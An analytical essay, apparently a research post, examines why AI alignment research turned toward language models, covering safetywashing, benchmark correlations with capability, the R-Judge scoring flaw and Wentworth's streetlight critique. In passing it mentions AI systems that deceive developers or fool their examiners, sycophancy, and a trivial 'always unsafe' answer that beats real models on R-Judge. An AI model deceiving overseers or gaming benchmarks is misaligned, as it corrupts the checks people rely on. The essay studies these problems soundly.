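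MIRI turned to public advocacy in 2023 partly because of the reaction to ChatGPT. Politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI's staff had expected, and the staff had become less hopeful about a technical solution.

The field was therefore changing direction before the attention arrived, but safety papers were still rare at the leading machine learning conferences in 2022. GPT-3 was a capable model but had not caused a boom, possibly because most researchers had limited access to it. OpenAI kept a waiting list for it until November 2021, and outsiders could never examine its internal workings. In February 2023 Meta released Llama, which was much better than the models most academics had previously been able to download and take apart. Safety papers jumped in 2024, after both the publicity and this improvement in access, so the timing fits both explanations.

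Better models should also affect some researchers more than others. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues for experiments on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trying things, often crude ones, rather than from theory, and it predicts the same for alignment. But in *Agent foundations*, a theorist describes the subject as agents in general, whatever they are made of, so the work doesn't require contact with any particular system. A new language model gives such a theorist little reason to switch. This fits the conference data, in which papers on agent foundations neither disappeared nor multiplied.

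### Models that follow instructions

GPT-3 was awkward to use as a product because it continued text instead of doing what the user asked. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, which it had trained with human feedback, a technique from alignment research. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion.

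This gave companies a commercial reason to pay for alignment research before the public had heard of it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes the argument that alignment in practice has become "business alignment", which means training models to satisfy preferences about summaries, code and edited text. Other researchers count the same work as safety, and *AI Safety for Everyone* includes training language models to follow instructions among its examples of influential safety research.

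Commercial demand is a good explanation for the growth of alignment training. It is a weaker explanation for the growth of interpretability, the largest subfield, because a company can sell a model without understanding how it works. It also does not easily explain why university researchers study models that deceive their developers.

The evidence best fits a combination of causes. Better models and companies' needs had turned alignment research toward language models by early 2022, and the attention and money that followed ChatGPT's release probably helped many more people join the field. Without ChatGPT, the field would probably have moved the same way, but more slowly.

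### Looking where the light is

A different explanation is that researchers drift toward whatever gives results. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued this in December 2024 in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which compares the field to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. One studies how to get an AI system to report what it knows even if it could fool the people checking it. After a few months she correctly concludes that she isn't making progress and moves to policy. The other studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep supporting him. Funders can see his results but can't easily tell whether they matter.

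Differences in dropout rates can change a field's priorities even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on a tractable one. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second give up each year, 8 people are left on the hard problem after two years and 32 on the tractable one. The share working on the hard problem has fallen from 50% to 20%.

Wentworth adds that many newcomers flinch from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to start, then find reasons to prefer an easier one. Companies adopt whichever theory of alignment is most compatible with building AI quickly. Wentworth blames recruitment through student clubs of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks most of their members lack the technical background needed to make progress on the central problems, roughly that of a physics postdoc.

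All of this could happen without an attention shock, though a shock would speed it up by bringing in more newcomers. A supporter commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment* recalled that five years earlier, researchers had openly said that the real problems were too hard and that they would work on something fundable instead. If that memory is accurate, the drift began well before ChatGPT.

Wentworth's account of recruitment seems wrong, at least for MATS. A commenter familiar with the program replied that only about 20% of participants in its last four rounds were undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations, posts on X and online courses all brought in more applicants than student groups. But professionals also need results to keep their funding, so the selection mechanism could still apply to them.

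A more serious objection is that researchers don't agree on which problems are central. One commenter pointed out that Paul Christiano, another leading alignment theorist, had published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky, and suspected that persisting with a doomed approach had done as much harm as choosing easy problems. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place and links to arguments for this. He also acknowledges that under his selection model the easy problems could be the right ones. His essay therefore explains how a distortion could arise without showing that it has happened.

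Leo Gao, an AI researcher, compared Wentworth's view to that of the language experts who dismissed neural networks for not addressing true meaning. Work that those experts considered shallow led to GPT-3. Wentworth answered that alignment research should still be relevant after other parts of the problem have been solved, and that most work on current systems would not be. He made a large exception for interpretability, which many safety researchers work on. He thought most papers on it were poor, but that it could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

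Another commenter believed the field's worst mistake was turning to real models too late. Early theory sometimes assumed that an AI had unlimited computing power, or that a strict boundary separated its reasoning from the outside world. A defender of the theorists replied that machine learning researchers routinely make both assumptions, and that agent foundations researchers were the ones trying to avoid assuming a boundary.

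MIRI may also have contributed to the shortage of theorists. A theorist MIRI once supported wrote that when it declared defeat, many people concluded that all similar approaches were doomed. Its extreme pessimism also discouraged people from trying.

### When capability counts as safety

Another charge is that researchers and companies relabel ordinary improvements as safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, and in 2024 they tested how easily it could happen. They combined the results of 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, into one capability score per model. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of results that captures the most variation between models. It captured about 71% of the variation among chat models.

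They then compared the ranking of models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, or standard test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for experiments on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
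| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore raise its scores on the first four benchmarks just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy.

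One reason for such correlations is the way benchmarks are scored. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Calibration is often measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, only because the first is right more often. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy in language models, but only a 20.1% correlation between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration.

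These results show that safetywashing is possible, but not how common it is. Ren and colleagues give one example: Google DeepMind reported part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure, though BBQ's designers had included that part only for comparison. But they studied benchmarks and did not compare researchers' work before and after they adopted the word "safety". A method can also make one model safer without making it more capable, even if safety and capability usually rise together across models.

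Later studies found that safety benchmarks have problems beyond their link with capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 143 test only single exchanges with a model.

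The link with capability can also depend on which score researchers choose from the same test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16. The main score also rewards a model that makes no judgments at all. If a fraction *p* of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores:

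2*p* / (1 + *p*)

In R-Judge *p* is 0.527, so this model scores 0.69, more than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested.

### A field framed around extinction

*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, argues that public discussion has made the field seem too narrow. The paper says that tying AI safety to the risk of human extinction may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction risk resist safety measures in general.

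To show how broad AI safety research is, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research and followed references from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 papers and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system unreliable. Only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues older safety engineering, such as that in aviation, and they still support research on extinction.

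The review is good evidence that research on everyday reliability existed, but its search method partly determined the result. The search included any machine learning work that used a word beginning with "robust", a term engineers use for many ordinary problems, and left out the web forums where much of the work on existential risk appears. It also ended on November 1, 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how the field changed in response. The review didn't measure any of the three drawbacks. To show that the framing drove researchers away, a study would have to find people who left or stayed out for that reason.

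Critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

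These experiments measured public concern, and their results may not apply to research because money a foundation spends on one field is no longer available for another, whereas people can worry about two things at once. However, AI ethics papers also multiplied during the boom in safety research, which makes large-scale displacement unlikely, though ethics might have grown faster without the competition.

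### The case for the new direction

The shift toward language models may have improved the field, because researchers who can run experiments find out sooner when they are wrong. MIRI worked on its 2017 program for three years, and Soares still couldn't say whether it had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI also kept most of this work private by default, so outsiders could do little to help find the cause.

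Work on widely available models is easier to check. Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers, at first found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models. When they extended the comparison to 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Desai and colleagues published their models' answers, so anyone can repeat the analysis. The field's growth has also brought in more potential critics, since most safety papers now come from outside the specialist organizations. These examples are encouraging, but without a count of replications before and after 2022, they don't establish that alignment researchers now replicate one another's work more often.

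Fast feedback is useful only if it measures the right thing. A team could raise its R-Judge score by calling everything unsafe. Wentworth's example of an AI that can fool its examiners is a deeper problem, because experiments on it would appear to succeed. The value of the new direction depends largely on whether the failures of today's models resemble those of much more capable ones. If they do, experiments let researchers practice while mistakes still do little harm; otherwise, the field has become better at solving the wrong problems. As with Drexler's molecular assemblers, nobody has run an experiment that settles the question.

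### Following the researchers

A study of individual researchers could separate the explanations better than counts of papers. It would start with everyone who published on alignment between 2018 and 2021, including on web forums, and follow their work to the present. It would pair each one with a researcher from a neighboring subject, such as learning theory or game theory, who had a similar career length, output and earlier interest in language models. The matched researchers had access to the same new technology, but their subjects didn't become a public cause.

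The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | When incumbents change topic | Who changes most |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | After November 2022 | Alignment researchers more than their matches |
| Technology | From 2020, as people get access to models | Both groups about equally |
| Commercial demand | From about 2022 | People with company jobs or funding |
| Selection of tractable problems | Hardly at all, but theorists quit more often | Newcomers without early results |

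Suppose the share of work on language models rose from 20% to 60% among alignment researchers and from 20% to 45% among the researchers matched with them. The estimated effect of attention, including the money it attracted, would be (60 − 20) − (45 − 20) = 15 percentage points. The other 25 points would have happened without the attention.

The study would also need to include entrants. If 100 incumbents raised the share of their work on language models from 20% to 60%, and 300 entrants with the same output per person devoted 90% of their work to the topic, the field's overall share would rise from 20% to (60 + 270)/400 = 82.5%. Had the incumbents stayed at 20%, it would still have reached (20 + 270)/400 = 72.5%. Entrants would therefore account for 52.5 of the 62.5 percentage points of the increase, roughly what we would expect given how hard it is to change topics.

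To rule out relabeling, reviewers would have to read each person's work, preferably without knowing the year it appeared. The sample of theorists would also be small.

The hardest part would be separating the effects of public attention from those of the better models that arrived at the same time. The early waiting list for GPT-3 could help. Some researchers got access in 2020 and others only in late 2021, before either group received much public attention. If those with early access moved to language models a year or so before the rest, the better models were probably the main cause. If both groups waited until 2023, attention or money is the more likely explanation.
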